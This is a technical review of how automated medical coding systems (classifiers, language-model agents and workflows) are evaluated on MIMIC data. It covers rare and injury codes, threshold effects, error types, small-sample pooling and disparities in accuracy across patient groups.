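To keep common codes from dominating the test, Yock and colleagues grouped MIMIC-IV notes by the frequency of each note's rarest code and drew 50 from each of the three bands. They then scored each code by its own band, since a note with a rare code usually has common ones too. The 150 notes contain 233 rare, 660 uncommon and 1,403 common reference codes.

The comparison included four systems: the classifier PLM-ICD, the fixed workflow CodeSeeker (the software behind *Code Like Humans*), an agent that chooses its own searches, and the agent's language model with no tools. In the table below, all the systems except PLM-ICD use Claude Opus 4.6. The results in the last three columns come from a separate set of notes with injury and external-cause codes.

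| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Rare injury | Uncommon injury | Common injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free agent | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Language model without tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

On rare codes, CodeSeeker scored 0.560 and PLM-ICD scored 0.227, a gap far larger than the uncertainty in either score. The advantage depends on the language model, as CodeSeeker scored only 0.341 with GPT-5.2.

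A classifier learns separate weights for each code, and it has few training notes for the rare ones. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the F1 of individual codes rose with the number of training examples up to about 100 and then levelled off. A system that reads the official index doesn't need examples in the same way.

Tools helped the agent on rare codes mainly by preventing wrong guesses. They raised Claude Opus 4.6's precision on these codes from 13% to 32% and its recall from 32% to 40%. Wrongly guessing a rare code lowers a model's rare-code score, even on notes that have no rare reference codes, because the score counts false positives.

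Combining systems had mixed results. When Yock and colleagues gave the agent PLM-ICD's suggestions as an extra tool, GPT-5.2 did better on rare codes but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, because it checked the suggestions instead of searching.

These scores depend on few patients. All 233 rare codes come from 50 notes, because any note with a rare code was placed in the rare band. Yock and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole notes when they calculated uncertainty. The sample also contains far more rare codes than a normal workload, so an average over all 150 notes would not describe a hospital's everyday error rate.

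### Injury and external-cause codes

CodeSeeker did well on rare codes, but its worst failure was on codes for injuries, poisonings and external causes. Yock and colleagues collected 153 notes that each had at least one such code, for a total of 480 codes. CodeSeeker's micro-F1 on these codes was between 0.010 and 0.027. It did no better on the common codes in this group, so rarity cannot explain the failure.

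Yock and colleagues attribute the system's missed place-of-occurrence codes to the fixed order of its steps. The system extracts phrases from the note and searches for each one, but the guidelines can require a place-of-occurrence code even when no phrase would prompt a search for it.

Motzfeldt and colleagues had already found signs of this weakness when they ran the system's index search on passages it had extracted itself and, separately, on passages marked by experts. For external causes, injuries and cancers, the search did poorly even with the experts' passages, so better extraction would not have fixed it. For mental disorders, eye disease and Z codes, the weak step was the extraction, so chapters with equally low scores can need different repairs. The system missed phrases such as "quit smoking", abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a history of stroke), and mentions of depression and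 anxiety.

The free agent did much better than CodeSeeker on injury and external-cause codes, though it still missed most of them. Yock and colleagues traced each missed code through the agent's steps to find where it was lost:

| Type of missed code | Never retrieved | Lost at verification | Lost at submission or in the final detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or poisoning | 66% | 9% | 3% |
| Mechanism, such as a fall | 86% | 0% | 0% |
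| Place of occurrence | 83% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Other external cause | 79% | 14% | 0% |

Most of the missed codes never appeared in any search result, so the agent could not assign them. The stated causes account for only 78% to 93% of the misses in each row. Between 74% and 95% of false positives were codes that the agent had looked up and checked before submitting.

Yock and colleagues attribute the agent's gain over CodeSeeker to adding access to the official index of external causes and an instruction to look for companion codes. Their experiments give clearer evidence for the tools than for the instruction. Removing all tools cut Claude Opus 4.6's recall on common injury codes from 24% to 3%. Removing the instruction barely changed Opus's scores but cut GPT-5.2's F1 on those codes from 0.322 to 0.091.

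PLM-ICD, which does not look anything up, had the best score on common injury codes. It may have learned which codes this hospital's coders tend to assign together, and coders at other hospitals may combine codes differently.

Selecting notes because they contain a certain code is a good way to measure recall, but it overstates precision. Suppose a code belongs on 50 of 10,000 notes, and a model finds it on 45 of them but also assigns it to 0.5% of the rest. Across all the notes, the model has about 50 false positives and a precision of 47%. On the 50 selected notes, its precision is 100%, because no false positive is possible. Yock and colleagues' injury notes have a milder form of this problem, since each contains at least one code from the two chapters but not every code the model might assign. An auditor also needs ordinary notes to measure how often a system assigns injury codes to notes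 that don't record an injury.

### Common codes that still fail

A model can perform poorly on some codes even when trained on thousands of examples of them. Sved and Lu reported an F1 score for each of their 50 codes. The highest, 0.912, was for Z95.1, which records a coronary bypass graft. The code for a history of nicotine dependence scored only 0.545, even though it appeared in more than five times as many admissions. The lowest score, 0.457, was for the code for a raised white blood cell count.

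Coders have some discretion over codes like these. Yock and colleagues describe a case in which the agent left out the white-cell code because the guidelines treat the finding as part of the inflammation it had already coded. A low score on such a code may reflect differences in coding style more than an inability to read the note.

In other cases, the documentation is vague. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, trained the language model Llama 3 70B on synthetic clinical notes and tested it on another 761. Its errors clustered in a few categories, especially psychosocial circumstances, the physical environment and functional limitations. Its F1 score was 0.767 for codes on social determinants of health, compared with 0.873 for frailty and 0.863 for advanced illness. Cook and colleagues attribute the gap to doctors implying social circumstances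 or recording them inconsistently. The model did well on some categories with few training examples and badly on others, so a lack of examples alone does not explain the errors.

Real notes may be harder to code than the synthetic ones. A language model wrote each synthetic note to fit a code chosen beforehand, so the evidence is probably easier to find than in a busy doctor's summary. When experts reviewed the labels on 100 synthetic charts, the classifier had 86% recall but only 32% precision on exact codes from the three domains. That precision figure may be too low, because the experts could reject proposed labels but not add missing ones, so some correct codes may have been counted as errors.

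### How one threshold produces uneven recall

A classifier can score a rare code sensibly and still never assign it. If its scores are accurate probabilities, they combine how common the code is with how strong the evidence in the note is:

odds after reading the note = odds before reading it × strength of evidence

Here the odds of a code with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the strength of evidence is how many times more likely the text is in a note that needs the code than in one that does not. Evidence with a strength of 50 raises the odds of a code that belongs on 30% of notes from 0.43 to about 21, a probability of 96%. The same evidence raises the odds of a code that belongs on one note in 1,000 from 0.001 to 0.05, a probability of 5%. With a threshold of 0.45, which Yock and colleagues used for PLM-ICD, the model assigns the common code and omits the rare one. To cross that threshold,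 the common code needs evidence with a strength of about 1.9, and the rare one needs about 820.

The usual way of choosing the threshold does little to correct this. *CoLa-ICD* (2026), an attempt to improve coding of rare conditions, still used the threshold that gave the highest micro-F1 on held-out notes. Common codes supply most of the decisions in micro-F1, so they largely determine the threshold for every other code. Sved and Lu fixed the threshold at 0.5 for all models to keep their comparison consistent, which does not adjust for rare codes either.

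When a model misses a rare code, an auditor can check whether the threshold or the scoring is at fault. Suppose five notes need the code, the model scores them 0.40, 0.38, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.12, and no other note scores above 0.20. Recall is zero at a threshold of 0.45, but lowering the threshold for that code to 0.30 raises recall to 80% with no false positives. The threshold is at fault here, because the scores already separate most of the notes that need the code from the rest. If hundreds of other notes also scored between 0.30 and 0.40, lowering the threshold would mostly add errors.

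Gan and colleagues recommend reporting the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. They warn against relying on the more familiar area under the ROC curve, which compares recall with the false positive rate. Any given code applies to very few notes, so a model can have a tiny false positive rate and still be wrong most of the times it assigns the code. PLM-ICD's average ROC area exceeded 95% on three versions of MIMIC, but its mean average precision, a measure of the precision–recall area, was below 70%.

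Singh and colleagues suggest tuning a separate threshold for each code. That should help for codes with enough held-out notes, but a threshold chosen on five cases may fit only those five patients. As a compromise, codes of similar frequency could share a threshold. The right value also depends on which mistakes do more harm, and that varies between codes.

### What kind of mistake the model makes

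Scores by category locate a failure without describing it. For that, Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *LearnActCoder*, sorted errors by type. Their system uses GPT-5 in two roles, one proposing codes and the other reviewing them. On 25 MIMIC-III summaries, its output differed from the hospital's diagnosis and procedure codes in 1,028 places, and a language model assigned each difference to one of six types:

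| Type of mismatch | False positives | False negatives | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gap: the summary seems not to support the reference code | 13 | 243 | 24.9% |
| Over-coding | 227 | 0 | 22.1% |
| Under-coding | 0 | 211 | 20.5% |
| Wrong code type, such as a mismatch of billing conventions | 110 | 23 | 12.9% |
| Wrong specificity | 64 | 67 | 12.7% |
| Other or invalid | 63 | 7 | 6.8% |

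Documentation gaps are the largest group of missed codes, at 243 of 551 (44%). If those labels are right, better reading of the summary would not recover these codes. But no professional coder checked the labels, and a language model may label a code as a documentation gap because it failed to find evidence that is in the summary.

Specificity errors are nearly balanced between false positives and false negatives, as expected if many come in pairs. When a model assigns K59.00 where the reference has K59.09, the scorer counts that one mistake as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. It counts only one error if the model omits constipation altogether. To count the conditions the model missed, an auditor should first match up these pairs.

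The types also overlap, because over-coding and under-coding describe the direction of an error while the others describe a cause. A code the model left out could therefore fit under several headings. The table also combines ICD codes with procedure billing codes. An audit would be more useful if it recorded direction and cause separately within each code category. A developer could learn far more from an entry such as "under-coding, never retrieved, place of occurrence" than from "under-coding" alone.

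Ghaffari and colleagues turned the mismatches into written lessons for the two roles to test whether the system could learn from them. On 250 MIMIC-IV notes, lessons from a separate batch raised the precision of ICD codes by 4.2 percentage points and lowered recall by 3.1, with no significant change in F1. The system over-coded less but under-coded more, so even a language model without a threshold can trade one kind of error for another. An auditor who tracked only F1 would miss this change.

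### Small counts and pooling

Finer categories have fewer cases each, so their recall estimates are less precise. If a code appears on five test notes and the model finds four, recall for that code is 80%, but one more miss would lower it to 60%. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five is 28% to 99%, compared with 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100.

A long list of codes makes this worse, because some will show low recall by chance. Suppose 1,000 codes each have five test cases, and the model's true recall is 80% on every code. About 58 codes will show recall of 40% or less. An auditor who investigates the 50 codes with the lowest recall could spend the whole budget on chance results.

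Large benchmarks have the same problem. Singh and colleagues tested 15,761 codes on 1,000 notes with an average of 13.2 codes each, or about 13,200 code occurrences, which is fewer than one per code. Their macro-F1 leaves out codes that never appear in the test and gives a code with a single case as much weight as hypertension. It can be used to compare two systems, but it gives almost no information about performance on any particular rare code.

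Cook and colleagues dealt with small counts by analysing only categories with at least ten cases. This removes some of the noise, but it also means the rarest categories are not checked for failures. A report that uses such a minimum should list the categories it excluded, so that readers don't assume they were tested and found safe.

The alternative is to pool related codes. Forty rare codes with five cases each make 200 cases. If the model finds 160 of them, the confidence interval for pooled recall runs from about 74% to 85%. This interval assumes the cases are independent and should be wider if many come from the same few notes.

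Pooling codes works when they are likely to fail for the same reason. Place-of-occurrence codes, for example, are governed by the same guideline, and a system has to find them in the same index. Pooled results are misleading when they combine codes the model handles well with codes it cannot handle at all. In Cook and colleagues' results, no chapter stood out as an extreme failure, although several categories within the chapters did badly.

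The model could find 160 of the 200 cases by missing one in five cases of every code, or by finding every case of 32 codes and none of the other eight. Pooled recall is 80% either way, but with the second pattern, patients with any of those eight conditions never get the right code.

The spread in recall across codes in the pool can distinguish the two. If true recall were 80% for every code, the classifier would have about a one in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of missing all five cases of a given code. Even one such code among the 40 would be surprising, and eight would rule out a uniform error rate. Five cases can therefore be enough to show that a code does not belong in the pool, though they are too few to estimate its recall precisely.

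The auditor should choose the pools before seeing the scores, since almost any weak code will look acceptable if it is pooled with strong enough ones. If performance within a pool turns out to be uneven, the next step is to collect more notes with the suspect codes. This can reveal serious failures. CodeSeeker's F1 was near zero on Yock and colleagues' 153 injury notes, for example, though its scores by frequency band gave no reason to expect that.

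## Errors by patient group

Two studies have directly compared an automated medical coder's accuracy across patient groups, both using MIMIC records from a Boston hospital. *An exploratory data analysis* (Shim, Lowet et al., 2022) tested a small neural network on MIMIC-III. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (Jones, Liu et al., 2024) tested three language models on MIMIC-IV. All four models did worst on adults under 30. Accuracy differed less by insurance type than by age, and least by race or ethnicity. This is early evidence on older models, and some of the results change depending on how disparity is measured.

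### Measures of disparity

An auditor first computes an error rate, such as the false negative rate, separately for each subgroup. Comparing how many codes the model assigns to each group would not work. For example, hypertension is more common in older people, so a coder that assigned it equally often at every age would be wrong. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) make a similar argument in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* about software that checks whether a treatment meets an insurer's criteria. They compare error rates instead of approval rates because the criteria legitimately differ between groups.

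The group results then have to become a single number. Four common choices are:

- difference = highest false negative rate − lowest false negative rate
- ratio = lowest false negative rate / highest false negative rate
- worst-group score = the lowest score of any group
- equality difference = Σ_g |P_g − P|, where P_g is the score for group g and P is the score for all patients

In the MIMIC-III study, the model missed 46.2% of reference codes for patients aged 18 to 29 and 34.1% for those aged 90 and over. The older group's rate was 0.74 times the younger group's, a difference of 12.1 percentage points.

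Shim and colleagues took the ratio from *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, in which Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) proposed it as a simple check on the worst case. The ratio can mislead when errors are rare. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, a model predicted who would pass the US bar exam. Its false negative rate was 0.24% for Asian women and 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of 0.04. Expressed as recall, the same results are 99.8% and 93.5%, a ratio of 0.94. The difference is 6.3 percentage points either way, so an auditor who reports a ratio should report the difference too.

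The worst-group score also helps readers avoid mistaking a smaller gap between groups for an improvement. Suppose a model scores 60% for one group and 50% for another, and its replacement scores 52% and 50%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2, but only because the first group's score fell, and the worst-group score is still 50%.

Equality difference comes from Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), who studied software that flags abusive comments in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They added up the gaps in error rates over a fixed list of identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and compared the totals for several models. The length of the list did not affect the comparison because every model was tested on the same terms. Jones and colleagues used the sum to compare age with race and insurance, where the number of groups does affect the comparison.

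### Averaging over notes

Shim and colleagues argue for sample-averaged scores, which weight every note equally, because all patients should receive equally good service. The choice of average changes the order of the groups in their results. Asian patients had a slightly higher micro-F1 than White patients (64.7% against 64.3%) but a lower sample-averaged F1 (59.3% against 60.8%). Patients with Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, had the highest macro-F1 of the four insurance groups but a lower sample-averaged F1 than patients with Medicare or private insurance. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that predict deaths in intensive care rather than medical coding, similarly found that conclusions about fairness can depend strongly on the measure and on how finely one divides the patients.

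Sample-averaging has its own drawbacks. Missing one code lowers recall by half on a two-code note but by only a tenth on a ten-code note, so scores are more volatile for groups with short code lists. It also counts hospital stays rather than patients, so someone admitted five times counts five times as much as someone admitted once.

### Fifty codes in MIMIC-III

Shim and colleagues retrained a published convolutional network, which scans text for short patterns of words, on 8,066 discharge summaries and tested it on 1,729. The model could assign only the 50 most frequent codes, and its micro-F1 was 64.4%, about three points below the original version's. All figures in the table are percentages except label distance, which measures how unusual a group's codes are.

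| Group | Share of training notes | Sample-averaged F1 | False negative rate | False positive rate | Label distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–29 | 3.7 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 2.9 | 0.746 |
| Age 30–49 | 14.2 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 3.3 | 0.684 |
| Age 50–69 | 36.3 | 60.9 | 39.5 | 3.9 | 0.610 |
| Age 70–89 | 34.9 | 63.6 | 35.7 | 5.0 | 0.564 |
| Age 90+ | 5.3 | 65.0 | 34.1 | 4.4 | 0.560 |
| Women | 44.5 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 4.3 | 0.613 |
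| Men | 55.5 | 61.4 | 38.0 | 4.2 | 0.615 |
| White | 70.1 | 60.8 | 38.7 | 4.2 | 0.610 |
| Black | 9.9 | 61.7 | 37.0 | 4.2 | 0.633 |
| Hispanic | 3.9 | 56.0 | 42.5 | 4.2 | 0.646 |
| Asian | 2.6 | 59.3 | 40.3 | 3.8 | 0.626 |
| Other ethnicity | 13.6 | 60.7 | 39.3 | 4.5 | 0.607 |
| Medicare | 55.0 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 4.7 | 0.579 |
| Private insurance | 32.7 | 59.0 | 40.7 | 3.4 | 0.653 |
| Medicaid | 8.8 | 57.8 | 41.0 | 3.6 | 0.658 |
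| Other insurance | 3.5 | 50.5 | 46.9 | 4.2 | 0.691 |

F1 rose with each successive age group, from 48.2% to 65.0%. Shim and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the notes by F1, to check whether some groups ranked higher than chance would explain. The differences by age and by insurance were significant (p < 0.001 for both). The difference between men and women was just short of significance (p = 0.056), and F1 did not differ significantly by ethnicity.

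The result for ethnicity is only weakly reassuring. The classifier scored 5.7 points lower for Hispanic patients than for Black patients, but if the test set had the same mix as the training set, it contained only about 67 notes from Hispanic patients and 45 from Asian patients. With so few notes, the test could easily miss a real gap of several points. The youngest adults supplied only about 64 notes, so the exact score for them is uncertain too. Shim and colleagues give no score for patients under 18, who made up 5.5% of the training notes.

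The paper's formula for the false positive rate needs correcting because it doesn't fit the reported figures. It divides a note's false codes by all the codes the model assigned, which is 1 − precision. A false positive rate of 3.8% would then mean a precision of about 96%. With a recall of about 59%, F1 would be roughly 73%, far above the reported 60.6%. The figures fit the usual definition, which divides the false codes by all the codes absent from the reference. An average note has 5.7 of the 50 codes, so about 44 are absent, and 3.8% of 44 is 1.7 false codes. The model finds about 3.4 true codes per note, so its precision is about 67% and its F1 about 63%.

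The definition matters because the youngest adults' code lists can be less reliable than older patients', even though the youngest have the lowest false positive rate and so look like the best-served group. Suppose a young patient has three reference codes and a patient in her seventies has seven (both counts are invented). At the rates in the table, the model assigns the young patient about 1.4 false codes and 1.6 true ones, a precision of 54%. It assigns the older patient about 2.2 false codes and 4.5 true ones, a precision of 68%.

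The false negative rates are also inconsistent. The paper gives an overall rate of 40.6%, but the overall rate has to lie between the rates for women (39.7%) and men (38.0%). At least one of these figures is wrong, so differences of one or two percentage points are not very reliable.

### Three language models on MIMIC-IV

Jones and colleagues used the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV and set aside a tenth for testing. Their three models predicted the 100 most frequent ICD-10 codes, some of which had been converted from ICD-9. ClinicalBERT and GatorTron processed at most 512 tokens of each summary, while Clinical Longformer processed up to 4,096. Jones and colleagues attribute Clinical Longformer's higher overall micro-F1 to the longer input. It scored 70.8%, against 60.4% for GatorTron and 55.9% for ClinicalBERT.

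| Group | Share of test notes | GatorTron micro-F1 | Clinical Longformer micro-F1 | Clinical Longformer exact match | Label distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–29 | 7.5 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 30.9 | 0.357 |
| Age 30–49 | 20.1 | 55.0 | 66.3 | 21.1 | 0.095 |
| Age 50–69 | 40.1 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 0.007 |
| Age 70–89 | 29.1 | 63.1 | 73.1 | 6.9 | 0.026 |
| Age 90+ | 3.3 | 63.4 | 74.1 | 5.3 | 0.092 |
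| White | 69.0 | 60.5 | 70.8 | 11.9 | 0.002 |
| Black | 14.7 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 12.5 | 0.026 |
| Hispanic | 5.2 | 60.3 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 0.029 |
| Asian | 3.2 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 0.039 |
| Other or unreported race | 8.0 | 58.7 | 69.2 | 14.4 | 0.009 |
| Medicare | 41.2 | 62.1 | 72.2 | 7.0 | 0.008 |
| Medicaid | 7.8 | 56.2 | 67.6 | 15.1 | 0.050 |
| Other insurance | 51.0 | 58.9 | 69.4 | 17.0 | 0.007 |

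The age pattern from MIMIC-III reappeared in all three models. ClinicalBERT had the widest age gap, with a micro-F1 of 38.2% for the youngest adults and 59.2% for the oldest. Medicaid patients had the lowest micro-F1 of the insurance groups in every model. Scores for men and women differed by about half a point at most.

Jones and colleagues also report that the models generally did worse on Hispanic and Asian patients than on White and Black patients. This difference is hard to see in micro-F1, where Clinical Longformer scored 71.0% for Hispanic patients and 70.8% for White patients, with margins of error of around two points.

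The age pattern reverses on two other measures, and an auditor who relied on either would conclude that the models work best for young adults. The exact match rate was highest for young adults, probably because a short list of codes is easier to get completely right. Young adults also had the highest area under the ROC curve of any age group in all three models, although the paper's text describes theirs as the lowest.

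F1 cannot exceed both precision and recall when all three use the same kind of average. Yet for the youngest adults, Clinical Longformer has a micro-F1 of 59.2%, a precision of 44.6% and a recall of 36.5%. Of the averages Jones and colleagues use, only averaging over notes could produce these precision and recall figures. But recall is undefined for a note with no reference codes, and common software counts it as zero by default.

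If notes with none of the 100 codes were scored as zero recall, the published recall gap between the youngest and oldest patients (36.5% against 70.6%) is too large. For example, if 30 of 100 young patients had none of the codes and the model found 55% of the codes on each of the other 70 notes, average recall would be 38.5% with the zeros and 55% without them. The high exact match rate among young adults fits this explanation, because assigning no codes to a note with no reference codes counts as an exact match. The age gap also appears in micro-F1, which avoids this problem.

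### How much one age group contributes

By equality difference, age looks far more important than anything else. GatorTron's total for micro-F1 is 27.9 points for age, against 7.4 for insurance and 4.1 for race. But age and race have five groups each and insurance has three, so the totals are not comparable. Dividing by the number of groups gives the average gap from the overall score:

| Attribute | GatorTron, published total | GatorTron, per group | ClinicalBERT, per group | Clinical Longformer, per group |
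|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, five groups | 27.90 | 5.58 | 6.28 | 4.50 |
| Age, without 18–29 | 11.84 | 2.96 | 3.40 | 2.73 |
| Insurance, three groups | 7.36 | 2.45 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| Race, five groups | 4.07 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Sex, two groups | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Age still ranks first, but in GatorTron the ratio of age to insurance falls from 3.8 to 2.3. The ratio of insurance to race rises from 1.8 to 3.

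Patients aged 18 to 29 account for most of the age total. GatorTron's micro-F1 for this group is 16.06 points below its overall score, which is 58% of the 27.90-point total. Without this group, the average gap for age is 2.96 points, only slightly more than for insurance. The poor result for young adults, who make up 7.5% of the test notes, is still real. But it is more accurate to say that the models do badly on adults under 30, and somewhat badly on those up to 50, than to say that they are unfair by age.

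Dividing by the number of groups still leaves the average gap dependent on how the groups are drawn. If Jones and colleagues had split the youngest group into two halves with the same score, the average gap for age would have risen from 5.58 to 7.33 points without any change in the codes. Weighting each gap by the group's share of patients prevents this, and gives 3.45 points for age, 1.80 for insurance and 0.35 for race. But a small group then barely affects the result, however badly the model performs on it. The list of group scores is therefore still needed alongside any summary.

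Small groups also inflate these summaries. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into anywhere from 5 to 150 groups and tested six measures of disparity, including the difference, the ratio and the average gap. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. In one of their scenarios, a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone then gives the group scores a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. When the measure is the variance of the group scores, Lum and colleagues correct it by subtracting the average sampling variance:

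corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ_k σ_k²

Here K is the number of groups and σ_k is the standard error of group k's score. The correction matters little for Jones and colleagues' five age groups, which are large, but more for their combinations of race and insurance, the smallest of which has about 0.5% of the test notes.

The groups also overlap, so the same weakness can appear in several of them. In MIMIC-IV, the median age is 48 for Medicaid patients and 72 for Medicare patients. Patients under 30 make up 13.5% of the Medicaid group and 1.0% of the Medicare group. If insurance made no difference, weighting Clinical Longformer's score for each age group by each programme's age mix would give about 71.5% for Medicare and 67.4% for Medicaid. That is a gap of 4.1 points, compared with an actual gap of 4.7. The calculation is rough, because micro-F1 gives more weight to patients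 with more codes, but it suggests that age accounts for most of the insurance gap. The age differences may themselves reflect differences in case mix.

### Label distance and group size

Both research teams asked whether a group scores badly because the training data contain few such patients or because those patients have unusual codes. They measured the second with label distance, which is based on the cosine distance between two lists of numbers. The distance is 0 if the lists have the same proportions and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let u be the average code list of the whole dataset, with one number per code for the share of notes that have it. Let v_i be note i's list, with a 1 for each code it has and a 0 for the rest. Shim and colleagues compute a distance for each note and average over the N_g notes in the group:

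D_g = (1/N_g) Σ_i [1 − (u · v_i) / (‖u‖ ‖v_i‖)]

Jones and colleagues average the group's notes first, into a list u_g, and then compute a single distance:

d_g = 1 − (u · u_g) / (‖u‖ ‖u_g‖)

In both studies, groups with unusual codes had lower scores. The correlation between label distance and sample-averaged F1 was −0.95 in MIMIC-III. For Clinical Longformer on MIMIC-IV, label distance had a correlation of −0.81 with micro-F1 and −0.97 with macro-F1. Group size correlated much more weakly with the same scores (0.43 in MIMIC-III and 0.22 with micro-F1 in MIMIC-IV), and neither correlation was significant. Both teams concluded that a group's resemblance to the rest of the data matters more than its size.

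In MIMIC-IV, the correlation between label distance and micro-F1 depends almost entirely on the youngest adults. Their label distance is 0.357, and no other group's exceeds 0.095. Without them, the correlation weakens from −0.81 to −0.15. The groups aged 30 to 49 and 90 and over are about equally far from the average, yet Clinical Longformer's micro-F1 is 66.3% for one and 74.1% for the other. The correlation was 0.26 when Jones and colleagues divided patients by race and sex, without age groups, and −0.49 when they divided them by race and insurance. Neither result was significant.

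The macro-F1 results support the claim more strongly. The correlation between macro-F1 and label distance is still −0.77 without the youngest adults, and it was a significant −0.71 across the combinations of race and insurance. Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, because a group with unusual codes has few cases of many of the 100 codes, and even a few false positives can then sharply reduce the F1 of those codes.

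The MIMIC-III correlation hardly changes, to −0.92, when the youngest adults are excluded. But Shim and colleagues' version of label distance also depends on how many codes a note has. If all 50 codes were equally common, a note with k codes would have a distance of 1 − √(k/50), which is 0.80 for two codes and 0.60 for eight. Young patients had fewer codes per note, so they would be further from the average even if their conditions were typical. Each mistake also lowers sample-averaged F1 more when a note has few codes. The strong correlation may therefore partly reflect the number of codes per note. Jones and colleagues' version avoids this, because a group with half as many of every code would have a distance of zero.

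The p-values in both studies are too low because the tests treat the groups as independent, although each patient is counted in four of them, once each under sex, age, race and insurance. Jones and colleagues' p-values correspond to 16 data points, but there are only 15 groups. The extra point is apparently the whole test set, included as a group with a distance of zero.

The evidence that group size doesn't matter is even weaker. Even with 16 independent groups, a correlation of 0.22 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The best evidence is that patients aged 90 and over make up only 3% to 5% of the notes but have the highest F1 of any age group in both studies. The models can probably apply what they learned from the many patients in their seventies and eighties with similar conditions. The data include no such large group of patients similar to young adults,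 so training on more notes from young adults might improve their results considerably. Neither study retrained a model with more of those notes to test this.

### What is known about newer coders

No published study appears to compare accuracy across patient groups for a medical coder built on a current language model. Yuan and colleagues, who tested such coders in 2025, warn that the models may inherit biases from their training data and recommend bias audits as future work. *Metamorphic Testing for Robustness and Fairness Evaluation* (2025) examines how the output of language-model coders changes when the tester alters the input, rather than how accuracy differs between patient groups. Working with an older design, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding*, tried to subtract the direct effect of age and sex from a coder's scores, but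 they mainly measured success with overall metrics such as F1.

Evidence from insurance software shows that this kind of comparison is feasible. Selvaraj and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the software, compared its error rates between groups on 7,166 cases that people had reviewed. They decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points. For most groups, the whole confidence interval lay within that margin. For race and ethnicity, both the differences and the samples were small, so they called the result inconclusive instead of reporting that the groups were equal. "Inconclusive" would also be a fairer description of the ethnicity result in MIMIC-III.

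The closest recent evidence on coders themselves comes from *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026), a Danish study that trained a model on the records of 1.8 million patients and tested it on those of 270,000 others. It compared results by medical specialty, which is only a rough guide to patient group. Micro-F1 on three-character codes ranged from 53% in child and adolescent psychiatry to 91% in clinical neurophysiology, which tests the function of nerves and muscles. Geriatrics was among the lower-scoring specialties, whereas in Boston the oldest patients had the highest F1. The two settings differ in many ways, including who assigns the codes, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that every coder is most accurate for older patients.

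Some of the low Danish scores reflect codes missing from the reference data. Edin and colleagues found that the hospitals' staff often left out secondary diagnoses, which are common among patients with several conditions. With a lowered threshold, the model flagged 25,529 cases of hypertension that the staff had not coded. The researchers read 50 of those records, and 37 mentioned hypertension explicitly. If staff omit more codes for older patients, the omissions alone could lower the F1 in geriatrics.

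## Whether a gap between groups is real and what causes it

In Shim and colleagues' MIMIC-III study, F1 was 5.7 points lower for Hispanic patients than for Black patients. The test set may, by chance, have included Hispanic patients whose notes were unusually hard to code. Staff may have recorded some people's ethnicity wrongly, or the two groups may have had different conditions, some of them harder to code. The model may also do worse on Hispanic patients than on Black patients with similar notes. The right response depends on which explanation is correct, and a gap due to chance needs no repair.

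### Chance

A group's score is an estimate from a sample of notes. If F1 varies between notes with a standard deviation s, the 95% margin of error for an average over n notes is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

In the MIMIC-III test set, 45 of the 1,729 notes (about 2.6%) came from Asian patients. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is 7.3 points, so the measured F1 of 59.3% is compatible with a true value anywhere from 52% to 67%. That range includes the scores of all the other ethnic groups.

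A gap between two groups has a wider margin than either large group's score, because both scores vary:

margin of a gap = 1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With about 67 notes from Hispanic patients and 171 from Black patients, the margin of error for the gap is 7.1 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 12.8 points in one direction to 1.4 points in the other.

These formulas assume that every note is independent, and they don't apply to micro-F1, which pools the codes from all notes. The bootstrap avoids both problems. The auditor draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample has as many patients as the original. Each time a patient is drawn, the sample includes all of that patient's notes. The auditor then recalculates the gap, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

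Drawing patients instead of notes matters because the notes of someone admitted five times for heart failure have similar text and probably lead to similar errors. Jones and colleagues count 145,915 patients behind the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, or about 2.3 summaries each. If the 45 notes in the example came from 20 patients, and the scores of notes from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would grow from 7.3 to about 9.3 points.

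The margins Jones and colleagues print beside their scores don't seem to include the uncertainty from chance differences between patients. They report GatorTron's micro-F1 for patients aged 18 to 29 as 44.30%, with a margin of 0.03 points. The test set probably had about 2,500 notes from this group, so that uncertainty alone should produce a margin of around one point. The printed margins more likely reflect how much the scores varied when the researchers repeated the training.

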